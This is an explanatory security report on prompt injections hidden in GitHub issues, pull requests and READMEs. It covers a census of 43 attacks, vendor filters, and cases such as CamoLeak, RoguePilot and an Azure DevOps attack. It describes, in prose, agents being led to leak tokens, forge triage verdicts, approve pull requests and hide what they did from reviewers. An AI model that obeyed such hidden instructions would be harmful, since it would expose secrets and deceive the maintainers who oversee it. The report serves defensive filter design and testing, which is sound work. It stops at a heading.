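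Almost all of the invisible characters were legitimate or accidental: emoji, flags, Persian and Arabic spelling, font variants and leftovers from copying and pasting. Most of the messages that could be decoded were demonstrations in repositories about attacking AI systems. Others were copies of one well-known jailbreak (a text meant to make a model ignore its rules), which spread because automatically generated lists of recommended projects import other repositories' descriptions.

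Only one message was an instruction to agents reading the README. Someone had used tag characters to ask language models, Copilot in particular, to compliment one contributor on each of their commits, use an honorific for the repository's author, and tell nobody about the request. Nakibly and Babo don't count it as an attack. They also checked 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories and found 587 more hits, none of which contained an injection.

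They conclude that invisible Unicode plays a negligible role in practice. This is well supported for READMEs but is an inference for issues and comments, where they searched only for HTML comments. They argue that this narrower search misses little, since 105 of the 107 repositories with README text addressed to agents used HTML comments.

The argument is reasonable, since an HTML comment is easier to write and works with any model that receives the raw text. But issues, unlike READMEs, come from strangers, who have more to gain from text that stays invisible when a suspicious maintainer opens the source. Only four of the README findings were attacks, which is too few to show what attackers prefer. Invisible Unicode is probably rare in issues too, but nobody has counted it there. Running the existing detector on the stored issues would easily show how common it is.

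### What deleting them would damage

The simplest filter deletes every invisible character, but it would also damage ordinary text. Graves warns about this for Indic scripts and emoji, and Robust Intelligence warns about it for flag emoji.

The damage from filtering out invisible characters matters less in an agent's copy of the text than on the page. A triage agent can label a bug report correctly without knowing which flag emoji was in it. The damage matters more with a coding agent, because it writes text back. If someone reports a mistake in a project's Persian translation and the filter has removed the zero-width non-joiners, the agent may copy the misspelled words into the project. Sometimes the invisible character is itself the bug, as when a stray zero-width space breaks a search, and the filter deletes the evidence.

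Freytag and colleagues propose a narrower test for version 18 of the Unicode standard. They call an invisible character "misplaced" if it stands where software can't reasonably interpret it. A tag character outside a valid flag sequence is misplaced, and so is a variation selector with no suitable character directly before it. Two identical zero-width joiners in a row almost always are too. A filter could delete the misplaced characters and keep the others:

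| Characters | What deleting all of them does | What a narrower rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into black flags | Keep valid flags and delete the rest |
| Zero-width characters | Changes Persian and Indic spelling, removes line breaks in Thai and Khmer, splits combined emoji | Keep single ones in scripts and emoji that use them, and delete whole runs |
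| Variation selectors | Changes the style of some emoji and the form of some Chinese characters | Keep only the combinations on Unicode's published lists |
| Direction controls | Can put mixed Arabic or Hebrew and English in the wrong order | Correct them instead of deleting them, as Leroy and Davis recommend for source code |

The rule for tag characters gives the most protection for the least disruption. They are the only group that spells out English without a code, and all the reports on coding agents concern them. A project that doesn't want to check for valid flags could delete the entire block and lose only three emoji. Zero-width characters need more care because many people rely on them for ordinary spelling.

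Freytag and colleagues want software to display each misplaced character as a missing character, typically an empty box, rather than delete it, and they give prompt injection as one of the reasons. GitHub already shows a warning on some pages that contain direction controls, but a row of boxes in a bug report would show the maintainer exactly where to look before assigning the issue. The boxes would not protect an agent that starts on an automatic trigger, so the characters need to be removed from the copy it reads.

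## How much hidden text is addressed to agents, and how much of it attacks them

Hidden text is common on GitHub, and very little of it concerns AI. Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for their November 2026 paper and found hidden text in about 4.9 million. The text addressed an AI agent in 2,281 of these and was an attack in 43.

The figure of 43 depends on where Nakibly and Babo looked, on the two language models that did the first sorting, and on a definition of "attack" that not everyone would choose.

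### Where they looked

Most of the items come from GitHub's API. Nakibly and Babo requested every public issue and pull request created between 1 June and 30 September 2026, one hour at a time, and collected 95,075,061. This set is complete, so they can calculate exact rates from it, but it contains no comments.

For comments, and for anything before June, they used GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, which added about 47.6 million items dating back to late August 2025. The number is approximate because the archive logs events, and one issue can produce several. The archive has become less complete. In August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issue volume that the crawl recorded, and it has lacked pull request descriptions since October 2025. It still looks like a fair sample, because where it overlaps with the crawl, text addressed to agents appears in issues at nearly the same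 rate.

The third source, which Nakibly and Babo counted separately, is the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories. Users star a repository to bookmark it or show approval, so stars roughly measure popularity.

### Why they didn't search for suspicious phrases

The obvious way to find prompt injections is to search for phrases attackers often use. Google started its 2026 scan of the web this way, then used Gemini to classify the matches and had people check the results. Google acknowledges that this method might miss uncommon wording. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also used keywords, 3,963 in total, to find about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses.

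Nakibly and Babo compiled 3,721 attack phrases and searched for them in a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and anything written by a repository's owner, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. Of those, 53 were ordinary English. Because people build defences against prompt injection on GitHub, the search also matched 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 tests of software that cleans up input or detects injections. The other 22 included anti-AI notices, checklists and games.

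A keyword search has a 94% error rate, but the attacks it misses are a bigger problem. One of the 43 looks like a plain feature request and contains no stock phrase, and attackers can write in any language. Nakibly and Babo therefore searched for concealment first and considered the wording afterwards. Their method did no better at picking out attacks until people checked the results by hand, so the error rate alone isn't a decisive objection to keyword search.

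### From 4.9 million items to 2,281

Their detector extracts HTML comments from the raw text. It skips comments inside code blocks and any with fewer than four characters, then discards the markers that well-known bots leave. That left 3.4% of all items, far too many to read.

Two OpenAI models narrowed down the items. The first, a small, fast model called gpt-5.6-luna, received each item's title, type and hidden text, and a rough description of the author (the repository's owner, a bot or someone else). It had instructions to flag anything doubtful, and it flagged 34,448 items. The stronger gpt-5.6-terra then re-examined these with the repository's name, which sometimes shows that a repository is a security lab, and kept 13,141.

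Because the text might contain attacks, Nakibly and Babo marked it as data and told both models never to follow it. gpt-5.6-luna is still a worrying choice for the screening, because it was the only one of five models to carry out any of the 43 attacks when they were later replayed. If an attacker's text misled it into rejecting an item, that item is missing from the study, since people reviewed only what both models kept.

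The count of 43 attacks is a minimum, and nobody knows how far the true total exceeds it. A spot check of the other 4.87 million items would not have narrowed the range much. If someone had read 1,000 of them at random and found no attack, that would only have ruled out, with 95% confidence, a total above about 14,600.

Next came template text. If a project's template asks agents to identify themselves, the detector finds that request in every pull request and attributes it to each contributor. To correct this, Nakibly and Babo downloaded every version of the projects' templates since August 2025 and compared them with the hidden text, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing. They treated hidden text as template text in any of three situations:

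- The two texts were identical.
- One contained the other and was at most twice as long.
- The words they shared made up at least 85% of all the distinct words in either.

This removed 7,890 items, 60% of what the models had kept. Nakibly and Babo didn't discard text merely for being repeated, since an attacker might also post the same thing many times. Loose matching is fine for a count, but a project that uses the same check to decide what its agent may read should require an exact match, because contributors can edit the template's text after GitHub copies it.

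Nakibly and Babo's team then reviewed all 5,251 remaining items individually. They threw out 1,901 false positives and tests that owners had run on their own agents. They also removed 1,028 markers that only conventional software reads or that had no reader the team could find, 11 declared security tests, and 30 commands meant for workflows rather than agents. A second reviewer relabelled 243 items without seeing the first labels, and the reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion. The team doesn't report how many disagreements there were, which would be useful to know because the final categories are judgement calls.

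| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments searched | 142,716,078 |
| With hidden text, after removing bot markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by the first model | 34,448 |
| Kept by the second model | 13,141 |
| Left after the template check | 5,251 |
| Addressed to an AI agent, after manual review | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

Attacks make up 2% of the text addressed to agents. Projects use 67% of it to coordinate or instruct their own agents. Another 16% steers what somebody's agent writes, and 15% consists of restrictions on agents or requests that they identify themselves.

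Overall, about 16 items per million contain hidden text for agents, close to the 13 injections per million web addresses that Khodayari found. The similarity probably doesn't mean much, since one study began by looking for concealed text and the other by searching for keywords.

### What counts as an attack

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests, whoever wrote it. They need this rule because the same sentence can be harmless or hostile. A maintainer who tells the project's triage agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while a stranger who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project.

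Nakibly and Babo exclude injections that owners plant in their own repositories to test their own agents, because these have no victim.

Researchers' probes are harder to classify. Nakibly and Babo don't count a probe as an attack if it can't do harm and is recognisable as a test, for example because it points the agent to an address that cannot receive data. They do count it if it sends data to a request-capture service, a website that records whatever anyone sends to it. Six of the 43 attacks used one. Researchers like these services because they can confirm that an injection worked, but the services can also receive real secrets. Nakibly and Babo also count a note that claims to be a test but asks the agent to run commands, since an attacker can easily make the same claim. This rule is sensible for a maintainer, who can't tell a successful probe from a theft, but too broad for estimating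 how many criminals are at work.

One account filed the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories. It required any agent that took on the issue to star all of the account's repositories, follow the account and fork the repository (make a copy of it) before fixing anything. A definition of attacks based on authorship would exclude this because the account owns the repositories, but the victims are the people whose agents accept the job. The harm is small. Nakibly and Babo count this as an attack, but not a project's request that every agent put its promotional header on source files, even in other people's projects. It is hard to see why they treat unwanted advertising differently from unearned stars.

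Authorship is a poor guide to whether hidden text in a README is an attack. The lead developer of one project hid an encoded instruction telling visitors' agents to buy a certain digital token. The developer had every right to edit the README, but the instruction is still an attack on the project's users. A more doubtful case is a README with instructions for coding agents to download software, start a container and train a model from beginning to end without asking the user. Its author may only have wanted to save users some manual steps, but the instructions remove a check that users rely on.

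Those are the only two attacks in the two million READMEs. Each also appears in a renamed copy of its repository, which brings the paper's count to four.

### What the 43 attackers wanted

The paper lists every attack with its goal and target. Counting them against each other gives this:

| Goal | Triage agent | CI agent | Code review agent | Any agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
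| Hijack the agent for another task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 43 |

Attackers who wanted secrets typically asked the agent to print its environment variables, read credential files, or send the project's GitHub token to an outside server. Workflows often keep passwords and keys in environment variables.

Eleven of the 16 hijackings are the bait issues from a single account, so fewer people tried hijacking than the total suggests. The most inventive one involved a small game bot on the chat service Discord. Players can request features, the bot files the requests as GitHub issues, and the owner's coding agent implements them. One player requested a new command that would secretly award a million points whenever someone used it, and asked the agent to hide this from reviewers. Accepting issues only from trusted accounts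 might not stop this, because the project's own bot filed it.

An attacker can try to forge a verdict by controlling what the agent reports. In Microsoft's agent-framework project, someone added a fake internal note to an ordinary-looking issue, claiming that the issue had already passed a review and telling the triage agent to output the values that let an issue through. The project used that agent to keep untrusted input out. Three issues in a Microsoft Azure project used fake instructions to change the labels on a different pull request and conceal the change.

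All 17 attacks on triage agents were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. These companies adopted AI triage early, and anyone can read their workflow files. Some attackers clearly did, because nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields. Seven of those nine were attempts to forge a verdict, which requires knowing what the agent's output looks like. But 12 of the 25 attacked repositories that still exist have fewer than ten stars, and these are mostly the bait account's own repositories and personal projects.

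Attackers put 39 of the 43 attacks in issues and the other four in pull request descriptions. Excluding the bait issues, nearly all came from accounts with no connection to the project. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still exists, the median account was 2.8 years old and only two were less than a month old, so ignoring new accounts would have stopped almost none of them.

### A bug report for gemini-cli

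The most elaborate of the 43 is the July 2026 attack on gemini-cli, in which a bug report concealed an attempt to leak the workflow's access token. The visible text described a crash on startup, a mundane and believable bug that would give a maintainer no reason to look further.

In the HTML comment, the author addressed the project's duplicate-checking agent by its role and pretended it was now in a special maintenance mode. The agent's only task in this mode was to run a command with its shell tool, which the author called by its real name. The command would have put a copy of the token in the workflow's environment, disguised so that GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs would miss it and named to look like the agent's normal output.

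In this plan, the token leaks only when a later step, which may be ordinary software doing its usual job, prints or posts it. The agent itself doesn't have to contact anyone, so monitoring it for suspicious outgoing connections would have found none.

Another issue from the same day contained a forged verdict for gemini-cli's triage agent, and the project received similar attacks in March and August. Most of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged in November 2026.

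### What an alarm would catch

If a project set an alarm for every issue, pull request or comment that contains hidden text, people would stop reading the alarms long before an attack set one off. In Nakibly and Babo's data, 43 of the 4,902,477 items with hidden text were attacks, or about one in 114,000. At the average rates, a project that receives 1,000 items a month would get 34 alarms a month and wait more than 270 years for an attack.

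The rate changes little with the definition of an attack. It is one in 189,000 without the bait issues and the six request-capture probes, and one in 91,000 with the 11 declared tests added to the original 43.

A classifier does much better than that, but not well enough. The models labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 manually reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 of those were. Another 101 were projects' own markers for their agents, which tend to use commands, as attacks do. Most of the rest weren't findings of any kind. The models also labelled 11 real attacks as text that steers what an agent writes, so a maintainer who read only the items labelled as attacks would have missed a quarter of the real ones.

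It would be wrong to conclude that the models were bad at this:

```
Real attacks labelled as attacks             32
Other items labelled as attacks              987
Share of alarms that are real                32 / 1,019 = 3%

Items with hidden text that aren't attacks   4,902,434
Share of these that set off the alarm        987 / 4,902,434 = 1 in 5,000
```

With help from the template check, the models raised a false alarm on only one harmless item in 5,000. Because harmless items heavily outnumber attacks, 97% of the alarms were still false. For half of the alarms to be real while the models caught the same 32 attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 153,000.

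A project could get closer than Nakibly and Babo did. Their models saw only the title and the hidden text, while a project's own classifier could also consider the visible report, the author's history and the markers that the project is known to use. But the task is getting harder, because text addressed to an agent is a weaker and weaker sign of harmful intent. In June, the crawl contained 133 items with such text, and 15 were attacks (including the eleven bait issues). In September, it contained 452, and four were attacks.

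The attack rate also varies widely between projects. Four of the attacks were on gemini-cli. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and about 7,300 numbers separate the earliest of these attacks from the latest, so roughly one new item in 2,000 was an attack, compared with one in 3.3 million across GitHub as a whole. If hidden text is as common in gemini-cli as elsewhere, about one alarm in 70 would be a real attack, and a company with a security team might reasonably decide to read them all.

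An alarm for hidden text requires someone to judge whether the text is an attack, a distinction that most projects will almost never need. A filter that deletes hidden text from the agent's copy doesn't require that judgment. Its mistakes also usually do less harm, since a triage agent can do without a note to human editors.

### What the count leaves out

Nakibly and Babo searched issues and comments only for HTML comments. In READMEs, they also searched for invisible Unicode, white formulas and CSS. They didn't search collapsed sections, image descriptions or attributes that GitHub drops in either place, so the study provides no evidence about those.

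They found no attacks in comments, but this is weak evidence that there were none. Their only source for comments was GH Archive, which captured just 2% of issues in August 2026. If it captured the same share of comments, and attackers had posted 50 attacks in comments, the chance that it missed all 50 would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%.

The census also leaves out visible injections, including those in titles, and anything in code, commit messages or the instruction files that projects write for agents. An attacker who targets an agent that runs automatically has little need to hide the injection, so the census could be missing a large number of visible ones.

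Microsoft described examples of both sorts in June 2026. Its threat intelligence team had seen injection attempts in public repositories that use AI tools from several vendors, but Microsoft gave no count. In one case, someone had put the instructions in an HTML comment on an issue, as in the census. The other took place on a fork of a major documentation project, where an AI bot could search and read files and open pull requests without supervision. The attacker presented the request as a diagnostics feature and directed the bot step by step. The bot proposed an edit containing an invisible image tag. If someone had merged the edit, the tag would have run a script in visitors' browsers and sent the attacker their session tokens, which keep them logged in.

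Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to find out which injections work before disclosing them or using them in real attacks. Nakibly and Babo could have excluded this case because the request seems to have been visible, or because it was a test in the owner's own repository, if the attacker owned the fork. Excluding such tests makes sense for counting victims, but it also leaves out attackers' trial runs.

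Some hidden commands target CI workflows, not language models. In November 2026, rulestack, a blog on the developer site DEV, reported that the security company Radware, which employs Nakibly and Babo, had found 83 issues, pull requests and comments with such commands hidden in HTML, across 61 repositories. Some workflows paste the text of an issue straight into a command line, where part of it may run as a command without any AI reading it. Nakibly and Babo excluded 30 such items from their own count for this reason, and the two sets may overlap, so the 83 do not belong in the same total as the 43.

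Filtering the agent's copy of an issue doesn't protect a workflow that takes the text directly from GitHub. Programmers can fix the workflow completely by passing the text as data that the command line never interprets, much as parameterised queries do for databases.

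## Removing hidden text before the agent reads it

A filter deletes some of the raw text of an issue or comment and puts the rest into the agent's prompt. The copy on GitHub doesn't change, so a maintainer who opens the source can still find everything the author typed.

A few lines of code can pick out HTML comments or tag characters. It is harder to work out what the browser would do with the text around them. A careful filter goes through roughly four steps:

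1. It parses the Markdown to find out which passages are code, and leaves those alone.
2. It converts HTML entities in the text into the characters they stand for. (An entity is a short code for a character, such as `&copy;` for the copyright sign.) Authors can write invisible characters as entities too, and the browser will convert them.
3. It deletes whatever its rules cover.
4. It repeats the check until nothing more changes, because deleting one passage can join the text on either side into something that the rules also cover.

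In the search-box issue, the third step deletes the note about the borrowed laptop, so the agent receives the same two sentences as the maintainer.

### Three ways to write the rules

The simplest design is a list of things to delete, such as HTML comments, tag characters and the attributes that GitHub drops. Everything else passes through, so the agent still gets the author's headings, tables and code. But anything the developer didn't think of also passes through, including things that didn't exist when the list was written. For example, a list written before GitHub typeset formulas would have had no rule for coloured formulas.

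A filter can instead list what may stay, such as paragraphs, lists, tables and code, and delete everything else. If this list omits something, the agent loses useful content, but the omission doesn't let hidden text in. People also notice such mistakes sooner. If the developer forgets to allow tables, someone will notice that the agent ignores them, whereas a missing rule in a deletion list can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

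A ready-made HTML allowlist may be unsuitable because websites use these lists to protect visitors' browsers. The published list for GitHub-style pages keeps alt text and `title` attributes, which can't run a script but can carry text to the agent. It also filters only HTML tags and attributes, so invisible Unicode tag characters inside a permitted paragraph get through. Even ordinary elements can contain text that the page doesn't show. A link, for example, displays only its label, but the agent also receives its address.

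Both designs try to predict what the page will show. The third design takes the agent's text from the page itself, and there are several ways to do that:

- The filter can request GitHub's HTML version of the issue and keep only the words. This is cheap, and it should benefit from whatever clean-up GitHub applies.
- It can load the page in a browser that runs without a screen and copy the text. This also accounts for anything the page's own scripts and styles hide, but the copied text can still contain invisible characters and white letters.
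- It can take a screenshot and have a model read the picture. Invisible characters leave no trace in a picture, and white letters on a white page are gone too. However, the model may misread an error message, and one wrong character in a file path can send a coding agent to the wrong place.

This design follows the definition of hidden text directly, so nobody has to write a new rule when GitHub adds a new kind of markup. But the developer has to decide which version of the page to treat as what maintainers see, since they use different themes and may or may not open the collapsed sections. Software that depends on the layout of GitHub's pages also breaks when the layout changes, as the small script for loading long threads did.

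An author can also edit an issue after a maintainer approves it but before the agent reads it. Any filter could guard against this by saving a copy when the maintainer approves the issue and giving the agent that copy.

| What the raw text contains | Delete known constructs | Keep only an allowed list | Copy text from the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Removes it | Removes it | Leaves it out |
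| HTML comment inside a code block | Keeps it, if the filter parses the Markdown | Keeps it, on the same condition | Keeps it |
| Attribute that GitHub drops | Removes it if the list has a rule for it | Removes it | Leaves it out |
| Markup that GitHub introduces later | Passes it on | Removes it | Follows what the page shows |
| Tag characters | Removes them if the list has a rule for them | Removes them only if the list covers characters too | Probably passes them on |
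| White text in a formula | Passes it on, unless the list has a rule for it | Removes it if formulas aren't on the list | Probably passes it on |
| Collapsed section | Passes it on | Keeps it if the list allows `details` | Includes it if the software opens the section |
| Alt text | Passes it on, unless the list has a rule for it | Depends on the list | Leaves it out |

A mixture of these methods is probably best for most projects, and it would need few custom rules. Once a project has tested what GitHub's HTML version leaves out, its filter could start from that version, keep only the tags the agent needs, and then delete misplaced invisible characters.

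### What the vendors say they remove

*How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (GitHub, November 2025) lists the company's rules for the agents it hosts. The first rule is that all context must be visible. Part of the reason is that when a stranger files an issue and a maintainer assigns it to Copilot, it can be unclear which of them gave the order. The agent works on behalf of the person who started it, so GitHub wants that person to see clearly everything guiding the agent. GitHub therefore displays the files it builds the context from and tries to remove anything hidden by Unicode or HTML tags.

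The same post then says that this "ensures" that only clearly visible information reaches the agent. That conflicts with the earlier word "attempt", which seems safer to rely on. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training page about the same product, makes the weaker claim that the filter removes hidden characters "such as HTML comments" and that this reduces the chance of hidden instructions.

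It isn't clear what the filter covers. GitHub's application card mentions only "hidden characters", which could mean just invisible Unicode, but Microsoft uses the term to include HTML comments. None of these pages lists everything the filter removes, so a maintainer can't tell from them whether it removes an unusual attribute or a coloured formula.

GitHub says the cloud agent also ignores visible issue comments from people without write access, an extra control meant especially for public repositories. That leaves the issue itself as the main place where a stranger can write text the agent will read, so filtering hidden text matters most there.

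Anthropic is more specific about claude-code-action, a component that runs its Claude models inside a project's GitHub workflows. According to the *Security* page in the component's documentation, it strips five things:

- HTML comments
- invisible characters
- alt text in Markdown images
- hidden HTML attributes
- HTML entities

This appears to be a list of things to delete, and such a list can miss hiding methods it doesn't cover. Anthropic acknowledges that "new bypass techniques may emerge" and recommends that someone review the raw content of everything from outside contributors before Claude processes it.

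That advice complements the filter, because a person reading the source can recognise strange markup that the filter has no rule for, and the filter can remove invisible characters that the person couldn't see even in the source. But following it is a lot of work for maintainers, who would have to read the source of every outside contribution and would almost never find an attack.

Nobody can follow the advice if the agent starts automatically. By default, only people with write access can start claude-code-action. A project can remove this restriction and let anyone start it, but Anthropic calls this a significant security risk, suitable only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as one that can only label issues. A project that removes the restriction has nobody checking the text before the agent reads it, so it depends on the filter and its limited permissions.

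GitHub puts more weight on limits in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the system as built with isolation, constrained outputs and comprehensive logging. A workflow with constrained outputs might let an agent propose a label but not push code. GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes an adversary may already control some components, including the containers in which software runs. Each layer is supposed to limit the damage when a layer above it fails. This design suits agents that start automatically, because its limits apply whether an instruction is hidden or visible.

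A developer can't assume that a filter on one GitHub product covers the others. GitHub's card lists the hidden-character filter as a safeguard for the cloud agent, but not for the command-line agent, GitHub's MCP server, or Copilot code review, which may put a pull request's title and description into its prompt. These products may still have filters that aren't on the card. A project that depends on a filter should check the text that the agent receives.

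### Does the filter recognise everything?

The case for filtering depends on the filter recognising every way of hiding text. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits found that GitHub stripped HTML comments from an issue before passing it to Copilot but let some other hidden markup through (*Prompt injection engineering for attackers*).

The premise was therefore false at that time for one of the best-resourced vendors. GitHub may well have closed the gap since then, but developers have no complete list of the ways to hide text. GitHub keeps adding features to its pages, and a filter has to handle each one correctly.

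An incomplete filter is still worth having. Deleting HTML comments would have removed the hidden text in all 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in issues and pull requests. That figure is partly circular because they searched issues only for HTML comments, but comments also dominated the results of their broader search of READMEs.

Most of the attackers in those results had no filter to get past. The attackers who read a project's workflow file to learn its agent's tools could also see which agent the project runs and look up what its vendor filters. If comment filters become common, the share of attacks that use comments will presumably fall.

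### Paths without a filter

The second premise was that all text passes through the filter before it reaches the agent. This was false in three cases from 2025 and 2026. In each case, the hidden text was an HTML comment, which even the simplest filter can find.

#### Copilot Chat and pull requests

Omer Mayraz discovered in June 2025 that Copilot Chat read hidden comments on pull requests, about two months before Trail of Bits published its test of the cloud agent. The two findings suggest that GitHub removed HTML comments from the text it passed to the cloud agent but not from the text it passed to Copilot Chat.

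When someone asked Copilot Chat to explain a pull request, the pull request's description went into the conversation, including any hidden comments. The assistant had the permissions of the person asking, so a stranger's comment could direct it to that person's private repositories. In Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, Mayraz describes getting it to reveal an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project, and to recommend a malicious package to a user who had only asked for an explanation. Images in the assistant's replies carried the private data out.

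GitHub fixed this by 14 August 2025. According to Legit Security, GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images. SecurityWeek describes a narrower change, blocking the use of GitHub's image service to leak data. Neither account mentions a change to what the assistant reads.

Blocking the images that could carry data out was a sensible first step, since it also stops leaks that begin with a visible instruction. But getting Copilot Chat to recommend the malicious package didn't require an image. If hidden comments still reach Copilot Chat, they can influence its answers, and the person who asked can't tell why it recommended what it did.

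#### Codespaces opened from an issue

GitHub Codespaces provides ready-made development environments in the cloud, with Copilot built in. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found that when a developer opened one of these environments from a GitHub issue, Copilot immediately received the issue's description as a prompt.

Orca first ended a feature request with a visible, silly instruction about how Copilot should speak, and Copilot followed it. Orca then hid instructions in an HTML comment. In the full demonstration, the hidden text led Copilot to leak the environment's access token, which usually gives read and write access to the repository and was enough to take it over. Orca called the attack RoguePilot.

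Opening the Codespace was a poor approval step, because a developer who does so wants a place to work and may not realise that it also gives a stranger's text to an agent. A maintainer who assigns an issue to Copilot at least knows that an agent is about to read it.

Orca published the case in February 2026, about three months after GitHub announced that all context should be visible, though the flaw may be older than the announcement. Orca says GitHub responded promptly and worked with it on a fix, and The Hacker News reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has patched the flaw. Neither explains what changed. GitHub might have added a filter, stopped sending the description automatically, or blocked only the route through which the token leaked. These changes would protect developers to very different degrees.

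Orca's advice to vendors includes not prompting agents passively. Copilot, for example, could wait until the developer asks it something. That would remove this path, but the developer's first question might well be about the issue, and the hidden text would then still need filtering.

#### The Azure DevOps server

Azure DevOps is another Microsoft platform for hosting code and running builds. Like GitHub, it accepts HTML comments in pull request descriptions, doesn't show them on its web pages, and returns them word for word through its API. Microsoft also provides an MCP server so that agents can use the platform.

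In July 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security demonstrated an attack that uses a hidden comment in a pull request's description. As the security vendor Secure.com describes it in *Invisible Ink* (2026), a reviewer asks an agent to look over the pull request, and the agent reads hidden instructions to approve it, start a release in a different project, copy a confidential wiki page into a comment on the pull request, and leave all of this out of its summary. Manifold got the attack to work with two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

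The person who opened the pull request had no access to the other project, but the reviewer did. Underhill (2026) also emphasises in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the agent uses the developer's permissions to reach sensitive data. The reviewer had the right to make each call, so an ordinary permission check would have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft had already built a defence called spotlighting into this server. It puts marks around untrusted text, without deleting any, so that the model can distinguish information from instructions. Microsoft had applied it to the tools that return build output and wiki pages, but not to the one that returns pull request descriptions. According to *Invisible Ink*, Microsoft had acknowledged Manifold's report but had not released a fix by 22 July.

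Extending the marks to descriptions would help, but probably less than deleting the comments, because a marked instruction still reaches the model. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its label. Spotlighting is also meant to stop a model from obeying untrusted text, but this attack only needed the model to copy the wiki page, which the server had marked as untrusted.

### Where to put the filter

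All three products read text that another part of the same company's software stored and displayed, so relying on a separate filter in each agent is fragile. Developers could leave the filter out of any new product. Microsoft (2026) found a similar gap in a different safeguard. Claude-code-action could remove secrets from the environment where its agent ran commands, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked the same protection. Anthropic fixed this in May 2026 by blocking access to certain files.

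GitHub is a better place for the filter. If its API offered a format that contained only what the page displays, every agent that requested it would get the same text, and GitHub could update the filtering rules whenever it changed its pages. The HTML format may already do part of this, but many developers wouldn't know to request it.

Model vendors can't remove hidden text as well as the software that fetches it, because only that software has access to where the text came from. OpenAI seems to delete tag characters before its models receive them, but it couldn't do the same with HTML comments. A comment might come from a stranger's issue or from a web developer who pasted in a page and wants help with it, and nothing reliably shows which by the time the text reaches the model.

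Many CI agents can request issues from the API themselves. If the filter cleans only the first prompt, an agent looking for more detail can still fetch the raw version of the issue, or open related issues that haven't been filtered. The filter therefore has to cover the results of the agent's tools as well as its first prompt. This is difficult if the agent has a command line, because it can then fetch a page in many ways.

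Agents also pass text to each other. A triage agent that reads the raw issue may repeat a hidden instruction in its summary as visible text. If a coding agent then reads the summary, a filter for hidden text will not remove the instruction. The maintainer could see it, but it would appear to come from the project's own software.

### Did a hidden comment reach the Copilot agent in 2026?

Sources conflict on whether the Copilot cloud agent's filter removes HTML comments. Microsoft's training page says it does, and the August 2025 test supports this. In April 2026, however, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that researchers had steered the agent with an issue containing an HTML comment.

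The security engineer Aonan Guan led tests of three agents that run on GitHub, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. They attacked Anthropic's and Google's agents through titles and comments on pull requests and issues. They hid the instructions for Copilot in an HTML comment, and SecurityWeek reports that this attack got past restrictions on the agent's environment and its network firewall. Only the Copilot attack needed a person's help, because someone had to assign the issue to Copilot.

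Several explanations would fit:

- The filter may have failed on this comment, or GitHub may have changed the filter since the earlier test.
- The filter may have cleaned the first prompt, after which the agent fetched the issue again with one of its tools and received the raw text.
- The visible text may have done some of the work. It seems to have asked for part of the action too, and the agent could have carried out that part without ever receiving the comment.

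The last possibility matters most for judging the report. A successful attack with instructions in both places doesn't show that the comment reached the model. To show that, the researchers would need to run the same issue without the comment and compare the results, or check the prompt text.

GitHub's reply doesn't settle it either. GitHub confirmed the findings and paid the researchers $500, but classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. That phrase better describes the wider design, in which one agent reads untrusted text and also has powerful tools, than a broken filter, which GitHub could simply repair. Guan likewise argues that the injection isn't a bug in any of the three products, because the agents are meant to read this text.

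Until someone resolves the conflict, a maintainer should assume that an HTML comment might reach the Copilot agent. The maintainer can easily check the source of a stranger's issue, for instance through GitHub's API, before assigning it to the agent.

### Testing a filter

Maintainers can test which kinds of hidden text reach their agents by filing an issue in a private test repository. The issue contains each kind of hidden text, with a different harmless word in each. They then run the agent and search for those words in its prompt and tool results.

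Testers should search the text sent to the model as well as its answer, because the model may receive a hidden word without mentioning it. If a product doesn't show users the full prompt, the tester can ask the agent to repeat the issue exactly, including anything that looks like a note or a comment. A hidden word in the reply shows that the filter missed it, but a reply without one is less conclusive because the model may have left something out.

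The tester also has to repeat this for each path the project uses. The same issue needs one test when someone assigns it to the cloud agent and another when an editor's assistant fetches it. A pull request description that goes to a review agent needs a third, even if one company makes all three products. Testing a dozen kinds of hidden text on each path takes 36 checks, which a script could rerun after every update.

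## Whether models obey hidden instructions that reach them

If models reliably ignored hidden instructions, projects could skip the filter and keep any hidden text they find useful. The most direct evidence on whether models do this comes from Nakibly and Babo, who replayed the 43 attacks from their census against five recent models.

### Replaying the 43 attacks

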